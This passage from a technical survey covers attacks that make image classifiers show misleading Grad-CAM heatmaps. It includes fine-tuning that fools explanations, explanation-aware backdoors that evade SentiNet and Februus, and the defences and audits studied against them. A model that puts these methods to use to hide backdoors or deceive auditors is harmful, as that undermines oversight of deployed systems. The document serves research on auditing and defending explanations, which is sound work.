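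A reviewer would soon notice that every photograph had the same heatmap, so in the third version a small random network generates a different pattern for each image. A fixed bias can't cancel a pattern that varies, so Viering and colleagues used a sawtooth function, which climbs steeply and drops back to zero each time it reaches 0.01. They fed it the sum of the new feature map's values and again shifted every logit equally, this time by the function's output. The steep slope gives the new map a large Grad-CAM weight, but no logit moves by more than 0.01.

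In the fourth version, the extra network leaves the heatmap unchanged unless the image contains a smiley sticker, which the heatmap then highlights. The original and altered networks were both 71.592% accurate on ordinary photographs and 69.048% accurate on photographs with three stickers. An auditor who tests only ordinary photographs would see only genuine heatmaps.

Viering and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who inspects the code or architecture could find the additions. They suspect that a network's spare capacity would make similar attacks possible without the additions.

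### Fine-tuning with a penalty on the maps

Heo and colleagues needed no new parts. They took trained networks and continued the training on ImageNet with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{map}}$$

The first term of the loss keeps the predictions accurate, and the second penalises heatmaps that differ from what the attacker wants. A dual attack uses a similar loss, but here the optimiser changes the weights instead of the pixels, so the false maps also appear on images the attacker has never seen.

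They tried three kinds of "passive" fooling, which makes the maps uninformative. One moves the highlights to a frame around the edge of the image, one darkens the cells that were originally brightest, and one shifts the map's centre of mass. "Active" fooling swaps the maps of two classes, African elephant and fire engine, in composite pictures containing both. The table shows how often each succeeded against Grad-CAM, with the network's accuracy afterwards in brackets.

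| Goal | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | – (72.4%) | – (76.1%) | – (74.4%) |
| Highlight the frame | 89.2% (71.5%) | 97.3% (74.2%) | 81.8% (73.7%) |
| Darken the brightest cells | 96.0% (72.1%) | 99.9% (74.7%) | 98.3% (73.1%) |
| Shift the centre of mass | 81.0% (70.6%) | 67.3% (74.7%) | 72.7% (72.4%) |
| Swap: elephant map | 1.0% (71.2%) | 76.0% (75.9%) | 4.0% (71.7%) |
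| Swap: fire engine map | 70.0% (71.2%) | 87.5% (75.9%) | 0.0% (71.7%) |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points, which a buyer without the original network would have no reason to notice. The success rates depend on thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose. For example, they count a centre of mass as shifted if it moves by a tenth of the map's diagonal, which is only about one cell on a 7×7 map. Swapping two maps was much harder than distorting them, and swapping almost never succeeded on DenseNet121.

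Fooling one explanation method sometimes fooled another. When Heo and colleagues trained networks to darken the brightest cells of the LRP map, Grad-CAM also met the threshold for 31.5% of images on VGG19, 46.3% on ResNet50 and 62.3% on DenseNet121. When they trained against Grad-CAM instead, LRP met the threshold less often, at 30.9%, 5.3% and 1.9% on the same three networks.

Fine-tuning might have changed what the network relies on, so the new maps could be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this with a deletion test on 10,000 images, using the DenseNet121 trained to darken its brightest Grad-CAM cells. Removing pixels in the order given by the *original* network's map affected both networks almost identically. Removing them in the order given by the altered network's map had less effect than removing them at random. The altered network was still using roughly the same evidence as before,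 but its heatmap highlighted other parts of the image.

Adversarial training did not prevent the manipulation. Heo and colleagues moved the Grad-CAM highlights of an adversarially trained ResNet50 to the frame of the image while keeping its accuracy both on clean images and under PGD attack.

### Backdoors that also control the heatmap

Grad-CAM tends to highlight the trigger of an ordinary backdoor. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, trained networks in which the trigger also controls the heatmap. They fine-tuned a ResNet20 on clean CIFAR-10 images and copies with a trigger, a white 4×4 square with a black border. For clean images, the loss rewards the correct class and the original heatmap. For images with the trigger, it depends on the attacker's aim:

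- In a *fooling* attack, the class stays correct but the heatmap shows a square chosen by the attacker. Accuracy on images with the trigger was 89.3%, compared with 91.9% for the original network on clean images.
- In a *red-herring* attack, the network predicts "automobile" and the heatmap highlights something irrelevant. The trigger produced the wrong class every time.
- In a *full-disguise* attack, the network predicts "automobile" but the heatmap stays as it was without the trigger. This changed the class for 99.9% of images.

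Accuracy on clean images stayed above 91% in all three cases. In the full-disguise attack, the mean squared error between the intended and actual Grad-CAM maps was 0.113. When a network was trained to manipulate plain gradient maps instead, the error between its Grad-CAM maps and the chosen square was 1.517.

Full disguise achieves the same result as ADV², but the attacker does the optimisation in advance. Anyone who knows the trigger can paste it onto any picture without access to the network or further computation.

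This also defeats defences that use heatmaps to find triggers. SentiNet's Grad-CAM mask overlapped an ordinary trigger by 0.706 on average, but a disguised one by only 0.001. Noppel and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate clean and triggered images using SentiNet's two measurements. Its accuracy was 99.4% for the ordinary backdoor and 61.2% for the disguised one, compared with 50% for guessing. Another defence, Februus, cuts out the highlighted region and fills the hole with a generative network. It reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised backdoor's rate stayed at 99.9%.

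### Explaining the lead over rival classes

If a shared shift can distort the map of a single logit, an obvious remedy is to explain the *difference* between logits. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, keep the Grad-CAM formula but replace the logit with

$$\Delta^c=S_c-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c}S_j$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. This is the mean version. Two others subtract the largest rival logit, or a smooth approximation to it called log-sum-exp.

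Subtracting one class's logit from another's cancels any amount added to all the logits. In the altered two-map network, subtracting the rival class's weights from those for "dog" gives $-1-(-2)=1$ and $8-6=2$. These are the original weights, so they give the original heatmap.

On four unaltered networks, the mean version's maps differed from Grad-CAM's by a mean squared error below 0.001. Standard training probably explains this. For each training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to class $c$'s weight for map $k$ is $(P_c-y_c)\,\overline{A^k}$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $P_c$ and the $y_c$ each sum to one over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the class weights, and weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights, pulls the average towards zero. When the average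 is zero, the mean version multiplies the Grad-CAM map by $C/(C-1)$, and normalisation removes this factor.

Piland and colleagues designed a target map called SHAM (salience-hoax activation map) to test resistance to fooling. For a 7×7 heatmap, it marks 28 cells around the edge and leaves the other 21 blank. They chose 28 so that the map would be about as spread out as the heatmaps of networks trained with human guidance on where to look.

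They first trained networks to sort images of irises into seven classes, one real and six fake, diseased or otherwise unusual. The networks trained towards SHAM, which learned to highlight the edge of the picture, scored 0.977 for accuracy, no worse than the 0.972 scored by those trained towards regions that people had marked.

For the main test, they fine-tuned four ImageNet networks towards SHAM for one pass through the training data, then compared heatmaps from before and after on 5,000 images. The table gives the mean squared error, so a lower number means the map changed less.

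| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++, mean | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| HiResCAM | 0.134 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.083 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |

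The mean version cut the error by more than half on the first three networks, which suggests that a shared shift caused much of the fooling there. It did not reduce the error on ConvNeXt. Fine-tuning may have changed the activations themselves in that network, which subtracting logits cannot undo.

A method can also get a low error without taking differences. Plain Grad-CAM++ scored 0.063 on ResNet-50, and its difference version lowered this only to 0.052. That gap of 0.011 may not mean much. By Draelos and Carin's proof, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should give the same map on ResNet-50, yet their errors differ by 0.015, so details of the processing can matter more than the choice between the two "++" methods. The experiment also had no control networks given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the change may be unrelated to SHAM.

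Piland and colleagues did not use insertion and deletion tests because they say these measure how the network responds to altered pixels, not how easily someone can manipulate its maps. That makes sense for ranking methods by how much their maps change. But a stable map can still be wrong, and without such a test we don't know whether the DiffGradCAM maps of the fine-tuned networks are accurate.

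The larger gap is that Piland and colleagues did not train a network to fool DiffGradCAM itself, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. The formula is differentiable, so an attacker could put DiffGradCAM's map into the penalty, as Heo and colleagues did with Grad-CAM's. The third feature map from the earlier example would already work if only "dog" had the weight of 40 and the bias of −1,000, because subtracting the rival's weights would leave the false highlight in place. This trick can't produce the same false highlight for every class, because the mean version's weights for any feature map add up to zero over the classes. But a developer may need to hide the evidence for only one class. A hidden layer that rearranges the cells just before pooling would move the highlights for all classes at once.

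### What an auditor can check

**Comparing explanation methods** is easy, and a disagreement can reveal an attack aimed at only one of them. When Noppel and colleagues trained a network to show a square in its Grad-CAM map, the error between the map and the square was 0.043 for Grad-CAM but 2.315 for plain gradients. But they also trained one network to fool Grad-CAM, plain gradients and an LRP-based method at once. In the red-herring version of this attack, the trigger always produced the wrong class, and all three maps came within 0.05 of their target. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence against tampering if the supplier could guess which methods the auditor would use.

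For shared shifts, the auditor can compare the usual Grad-CAM map with one computed from the gradient of the *probability*:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=P_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}-\sum_{j'}P_{j'}\frac{\partial S_{j'}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

The sum subtracts an average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities, so a shared shift cancels here too. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) likewise proves that a Grad-CAM map made this way combines the ordinary maps for all the classes. In Lerma and Lucas's VGG19 experiment, these maps stayed on the ball and the dog while the ordinary ones moved to the corner. However, the gradients become tiny when the network is almost certain, so rounding errors may matter.

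**Testing the weights** works best with a clean copy of the network. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Noppel and colleagues, reports that their backdoors changed the weights more than ordinary backdoors did. Without a clean copy, an auditor can still count the feature maps, look for unexplained connections and check for extreme biases. For a pooled network, the auditor can also average the last layer's weights over all classes. If the average is far from zero, subtracting it from every class's weights removes a shared shift in that layer and leaves the predictions unchanged.

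Adding random noise to the model's weights is less useful. When Heo and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an original and a manipulated ResNet50, accuracy fell in much the same way for both, and the manipulated model's misleading heatmaps largely remained.

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, compared clean and backdoored networks. Their results suggested that much of the attack is carried by the learned parameters of batch normalisation layers. These layers, which many networks contain, rescale each channel using stored averages and then apply a learned scale and offset. At test time, the researchers replaced them with a version that has no learned parameters and uses the averages of the current batch. This reduced the success rate of a red-herring attack on Grad-CAM from 100% to 1%, and raised accuracy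 on images with the trigger from 10% to 84%.

The defence works best with batches of more than five images, and the network must have batch normalisation layers because the defence replaces them. Kadir and colleagues also attacked networks without these layers, and the red-herring attack still produced the wrong class every time.

**Occluding the input**, as in the earlier test with grey squares, measures the network's behaviour directly, so it doesn't depend on the formula for a heatmap. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the logit, and the two-map network with a shared shift shows why:

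| Region covered | Logit for "dog" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 88% |
| Top-left | 2 | 62% |
| Bottom-right | 1 | 82% |

Judged by the logit, the bottom-right matters more, in agreement with the false heatmap. The probability gives the right answer.

Occlusion can also expose a fully disguised backdoor, but only on an image that contains the trigger, so an auditor who has only clean images can't use it for this. When the trigger is present, covering the small square should change the prediction from "automobile" to the correct class, even though the heatmap doesn't highlight the square.

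A supplier might prepare for this check too. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) extended model manipulation to explanation methods that only query the network, as occlusion does. A network could, for instance, be trained to recognise photographs with grey squares and produce different outputs for them. Auditors can make this harder by varying the mask's shape and fill and not telling the supplier in advance which masks they will use.

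## Smoothing and training methods that make heatmaps harder to manipulate

Defenders can smooth out abrupt local changes when computing heatmaps, or train the network so that small changes to an image have less effect on its heatmaps. They can also compare several explanation methods. Most tests of these remedies used pixel-level maps, so the results may not apply to Grad-CAM.

### Smoothing the explanation

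Dombrowski and colleagues propose a defence called β-smoothing, which computes the heatmap from a copy of the network that uses softplus, with β around 1, in place of ReLU. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction. By their curvature theorem, a small β limits how fast a gradient map can change. In their tests, lowering β restored the original maps of manipulated images, as did SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image.

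For a network with only one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods can give the same result. Take a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Its slope is 1 when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so if we subtract random noise $\epsilon$ from $x$ many times, the average slope is the probability that $\epsilon$ is less than $x$. For logistic noise, which has a bell-shaped distribution, this is

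$$P(\epsilon<x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta x}}$$

This is also the slope of softplus. At $x=0.5$ with $\beta=1$, both give 0.62. A smaller β corresponds to wider noise.

The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, where SmoothGrad adds noise only to the pixels while β-smoothing smooths every unit in every layer. The two methods still produce similar-looking maps, but β-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

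An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this with β at 0.8, and the manipulated maps ended up further from their targets than in attacks on ordinary maps, even though the images were changed about as much or more. But five of the six attacks on smoothed maps ran for at most 500 steps, while five of the six on ordinary maps ran for 1,500. A smoother function may need fewer steps, but the test would have been fairer with the same number for both.

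Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, also attacked smoothed maps directly. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged each map over random points in a small ball around the image. The table gives Kendall's tau between the maps before and after the attack, so a higher number means a more stable map. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, and IG-NORM and IGR train the network to keep its maps stable.

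| Map | Ordinary training | TRADES | IG-NORM | IGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient, smoothed | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

Smoothing made integrated gradients more stable on the ordinary network but made little difference to plain gradients. Changing the training improved stability much more, and smoothing the specially trained networks' maps usually made the maps slightly less stable.

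β-smoothing may be less effective for Grad-CAM. In a pooled network, an attacker can change the map only by changing the activations. Softplus removes the jumps in a unit's slope, but the slope can still be as high as 1, as with ReLU, so the activations can still respond steeply to the pixels.

Nobody seems to have published a test of β-smoothed Grad-CAM against altered images. Kadir and colleagues tested softplus smoothing on Grad-CAM against backdoored networks, but the median rank correlation with the original network's maps stayed below 0.3. This is unsurprising, because a backdoored network has learned to produce the false map, and smoothing its activation functions doesn't undo that training.

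Averaging over noisy copies of the image may suit Grad-CAM better, because it averages the activations as well as the gradients. Smooth Grad-CAM++ applies this averaging to Grad-CAM++. In the noise test in *CF-CAM*, which didn't include an attack, Smooth Grad-CAM++ was only about as stable as plain Grad-CAM++.

### Training the map to react to an attack

Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence against their own attack, ADV², which changes the class and keeps the heatmap looking normal. Their defence, adversarial interpretation distillation, trains the explanation method so that its map changes visibly under such an attack. It applies to RTS, in which a separate network $g$ with weights $\theta$ draws the heatmap. Training alternates between the usual RTS loss and

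$$\ell_{\mathrm{aid}}(\theta)=-\lVert g(x;\theta)-g(\mathcal{A}(x);\theta)\rVert_1$$

where $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the image after an ADV² attack. Because of the minus sign, minimising this loss pushes the maps of the clean and attacked images *apart*.

After this training, ADV² no longer produced normal-looking maps, while the maps of clean images stayed almost the same. The maps also changed more when random noise caused a wrong prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested two noise levels, which caused errors on 3% and 30% of images. To be useful as a detector, the maps would also have to stay stable on noisy images that the network still classified correctly.

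The defence was tested only on RTS, and it doesn't transfer easily to Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM has no weights of its own to train. A defender would have to retrain the classifier, which could change its predictions.

### Training the map to stay the same

Other methods train the classifier to keep its maps stable. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) tested one called ATEX against two attacks. One made the map highlight a random 5×5-pixel region, and the other suppressed the 50 most important pixels in the map. ATEX kept the maps more stable than softplus alone did, and its relative advantage grew as the attacks got stronger.

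Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, apply the idea to Grad-CAM. Their method, EGAT, adds three terms to the usual classification loss:

- The adversarial term makes a PGD example $x'$ of each image and penalises changes in the class probabilities and in the Grad-CAM map $\Phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x')\big)+0.2\,\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\rVert_2$$

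KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

- The guidance term pushes the heatmap towards a guide map, so that the network learns to rely on meaningful regions. To avoid paying people to outline objects, the guide is simply a greyscale copy of the photograph.
- The regularising term blends pairs of images from the same class, and asks for the right label and a correspondingly blended heatmap. It also favours small maps.

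The greyscale guide is a questionable choice because, for a black dog on snow, it steers the network towards highlighting the snow. When Chen, Chen and colleagues used regions marked by people instead, accuracy on photographs from one unfamiliar source rose from 46.6% to 56.8%.

They trained ResNet-50 on eight datasets, four of everyday photographs and four of wildlife-camera images. Accuracy on clean images averaged 84.8% with ordinary training and 85.7% with EGAT. The next table gives average accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack with ε = 0.02 and average scores on two heatmap tests. A good heatmap should score high on the test that removes the highlighted region and low on the test that keeps only that region.

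| Training | Accuracy under attack | Fall in class probability, region removed | Fall in class probability, only region kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.1% | 32.6 points | 25.1 points |
| EGAT without guidance | 58.1% | 37.4 points | 28.2 points |
| EGAT | 56.5% | 42.0 points | 34.3 points |

EGAT made the predictions much harder to attack, but on average the guidance term didn't help with this. The term's effect on the heatmaps was mixed. With guidance, removing the highlighted region hurt the prediction more, but keeping only that region preserved less of the class probability.

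There is much less evidence on map stability. Chen, Chen and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for three photographs before and after PGD, and EGAT's maps stay on the dogs in all three. But they used PGD to change the predicted class, not the map, and they don't report how far the maps moved on average. They also never removed the map-stability penalty by itself, so we don't know what it adds to ordinary adversarial training. Boopathy and colleagues attacked CAM directly and showed that a similar penalty made it more stable.

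EGAT's mathematical analysis does not settle the question either, because it treats the heatmap as the gradient with respect to the pixels, while the experiments mainly use Grad-CAM.

EGAT increases training time by a reported 16% and adds no computation when the network is run. PGD requires several extra passes through the network for each batch of training images, so the 16% is probably relative to another robust training method.

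### Guarantees for heatmaps

Tests like these cover only the attacks that someone tried, whereas a certificate covers every perturbation up to a given size. The sizes certified so far are small. Distances in the table are straight-line distances over all pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1.

| Source | Heatmaps covered | What the certificate guarantees | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
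| Gu and colleagues | CAM on small networks | The set of brightest cells stays the same | 0.0009 per pixel value in one example |
| Anani and colleagues | 12 methods, including CAM and Grad-CAM | Certified pixels stay in, or out of, the top $K$% of a smoothed map | Distance of 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Wang and Kong | Smoothed gradient-based maps, tested on integrated gradients | The cosine similarity stays above a minimum | Distance of 0.5 to 2.0 on ImageNet |

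For comparison, an attack that changes every value in a 224×224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 12.2. None of these certificates comes close to covering the full range of such attacks.

Anani and colleagues can certify larger distances by adding more noise or by requiring a pixel to keep its status in a larger share of noisy copies. Adding more noise reduced the number of certified pixels for most methods. When they raised the required share from 75% to 95%, no method had any certified pixels, because they used only 100 copies. Even if a pixel is in the top $K$% in all 100, we can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is above 93.3%.

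Wang and Kong compare the smoothed maps $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ of the original and altered images. Each map is an average over a ball around its image. Where the balls overlap, both averages include the same points, so only the remaining points can make the maps differ. This gives

$$\cos\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\ge\frac{\lVert h(x)\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h(x)\rVert^2+M^2\,(V_U/V_S)^2}}$$

$M$ is the largest size the unsmoothed map can have, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ is the total volume that lies in exactly one of the two balls. Complete overlap would guarantee a similarity of 1.

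On ImageNet, the guaranteed similarity was only 0.17 to 0.30. The maps $P$ and $Q$ from the comparison of measures have peaks in opposite corners but a cosine similarity of 0.6, so a guarantee of 0.30 doesn't rule out moving the peak across the image.

With the settings Wang and Kong used on ImageNet, the similarity of the images also has almost no effect on the formula's result, because there are so many pixels. In 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 with centres 0.5 apart share almost none of their volume, so $V_U/V_S$ is about 2, its maximum, as it would be for two images far apart.

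Two other guarantees cover gradient maps. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) certifies, for a modified form of SmoothGrad, how many of the top pixels must stay among the top when the image is perturbed. With SmoothGrad's usual settings the bounds were vacuous, partly because 50 noisy copies of the image are too few. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) bounds how far a plain gradient map can move when someone changes the image or the network's weights by a limited amount. Its certificates could therefore limit the effect of some kinds of model manipulation, but they don't cover Grad-CAM.

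### Checking several explanation methods

An attack designed for one explanation method may look suspicious under another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making ADV² images against each of four methods and drawing heatmaps of those images with all four. The table gives the average distance between the clean and attacked maps on ResNet, which must be small for an attack to go unnoticed.

| Heatmap drawn with | Attack on plain gradient | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Ordinary PGD |
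|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The distance is always smallest for the method the attack targeted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacks transfer poorly, producing results comparable to ordinary PGD's on other methods. This conclusion is too strong for the attack on CAM, whose distances were 36% smaller than PGD's on MASK and 41% smaller on RTS. The attack on MASK, by contrast, changed the RTS map more than three times as much as PGD did.

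Subramanya and colleagues seem to have found the opposite with patches. They trained patches to stay out of the Grad-CAM map of GAIN, the network trained to highlight outlined objects, and then made occlusion maps by sliding a small black box over the image. The hidden patches accounted for 31.59% of the occlusion map, compared with 80.44% for ordinary patches, although the training had not targeted occlusion.

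The two results are compatible because they measure different kinds of success. ADV² has to reproduce a whole heatmap, whereas the patch only has to keep one square from standing out, and many different heatmaps would achieve that. The patch also didn't fully succeed, because it covers 8.2% of the image but has a 31.59% share of the occlusion map, making it almost four times as bright as the average region. A reviewer would have a good chance of spotting it there, but not in the Grad-CAM map, where its share was 3.2%.

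A smaller share of the heatmap also doesn't necessarily mean that the patch matters less. Suppose covering parts of an ordinary patch lowers the target logit by 40 in total, and covering parts of the scene lowers it by 10. The patch then has 80% of the map. If a hidden patch works together with the scene, so that covering the scene lowers the logit by 87, the patch's share falls to 31% even though covering it still lowers the logit by 40.

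Zhang and colleagues suggest using several explanation methods as a defence, but they note that the methods often disagree, so the defender has to decide which disagreements are suspicious. They also note that an attacker could add a loss term for every method, though they left testing this to future work. Noppel and colleagues have already fooled three methods at once by changing the network's weights, so combining methods with different formulas doesn't guarantee protection.

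To show that the same is possible by changing only the image, an experiment would need one perturbation that passes every check at once. Separate averages aren't enough, because if each of three maps looks normal on 90% of attacked images, all three might look normal together on only 70%. The experiment would also need ordinary PGD images for comparison and clean images to set the false-alarm rate. Testing another explanation method, unknown to the attacker, would show whether the attack had found a general weakness or only fitted the methods in its loss.

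The Minority Reports defence relies on the fact that occluding the *entire* adversarial patch with a square removes all of the attacker's influence. A small sliding box may leave enough of the patch uncovered to keep the wrong label. A square of moderate size also helps little against perturbations spread over the whole image, since it removes only part of them.

### Stable maps and faithful maps

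A heatmap is stable if small changes to the image barely alter it, and faithful if it shows what the network's answer depends on. A program that always returned the same red circle would be perfectly stable and would pass any certificate that only limits how much a heatmap can change, but it would show nothing about the network.

Smoothing can lead towards a heatmap that no longer depends on the image submitted. Wang and Kong note that as the radius of the ball goes to infinity, two images end up with the same smoothed map and a similarity of 1. Training has the same problem, because EGAT's stability penalty is zero for a constant map. EGAT's greyscale guide prevents a constant map, but a heatmap that copied the guide exactly would show the photograph's brightness and look the same for every class.

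A deletion test doesn't always expose an uninformative map. The grid-like gradient maps that Anani and colleagues could easily certify were no use for locating objects, yet deleting the marked pixels sharply reduced the network's confidence. The researchers think the grid of deleted pixels disrupted the prediction even though it didn't correspond to the relevant regions. Random masks with the same grid-like texture would be a useful control.

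Low scores for heatmap movement, including those for Piland and colleagues' DiffGradCAM, can be misleading for the same reason. A better test would include both changes that leave the evidence in place and changes that move it. If a small perturbation doesn't change how covering each region affects the model's output, the heatmap should stay the same. If a patch determines the prediction, the heatmap should move to the patch. The constant red circle passes only the first part of this test.
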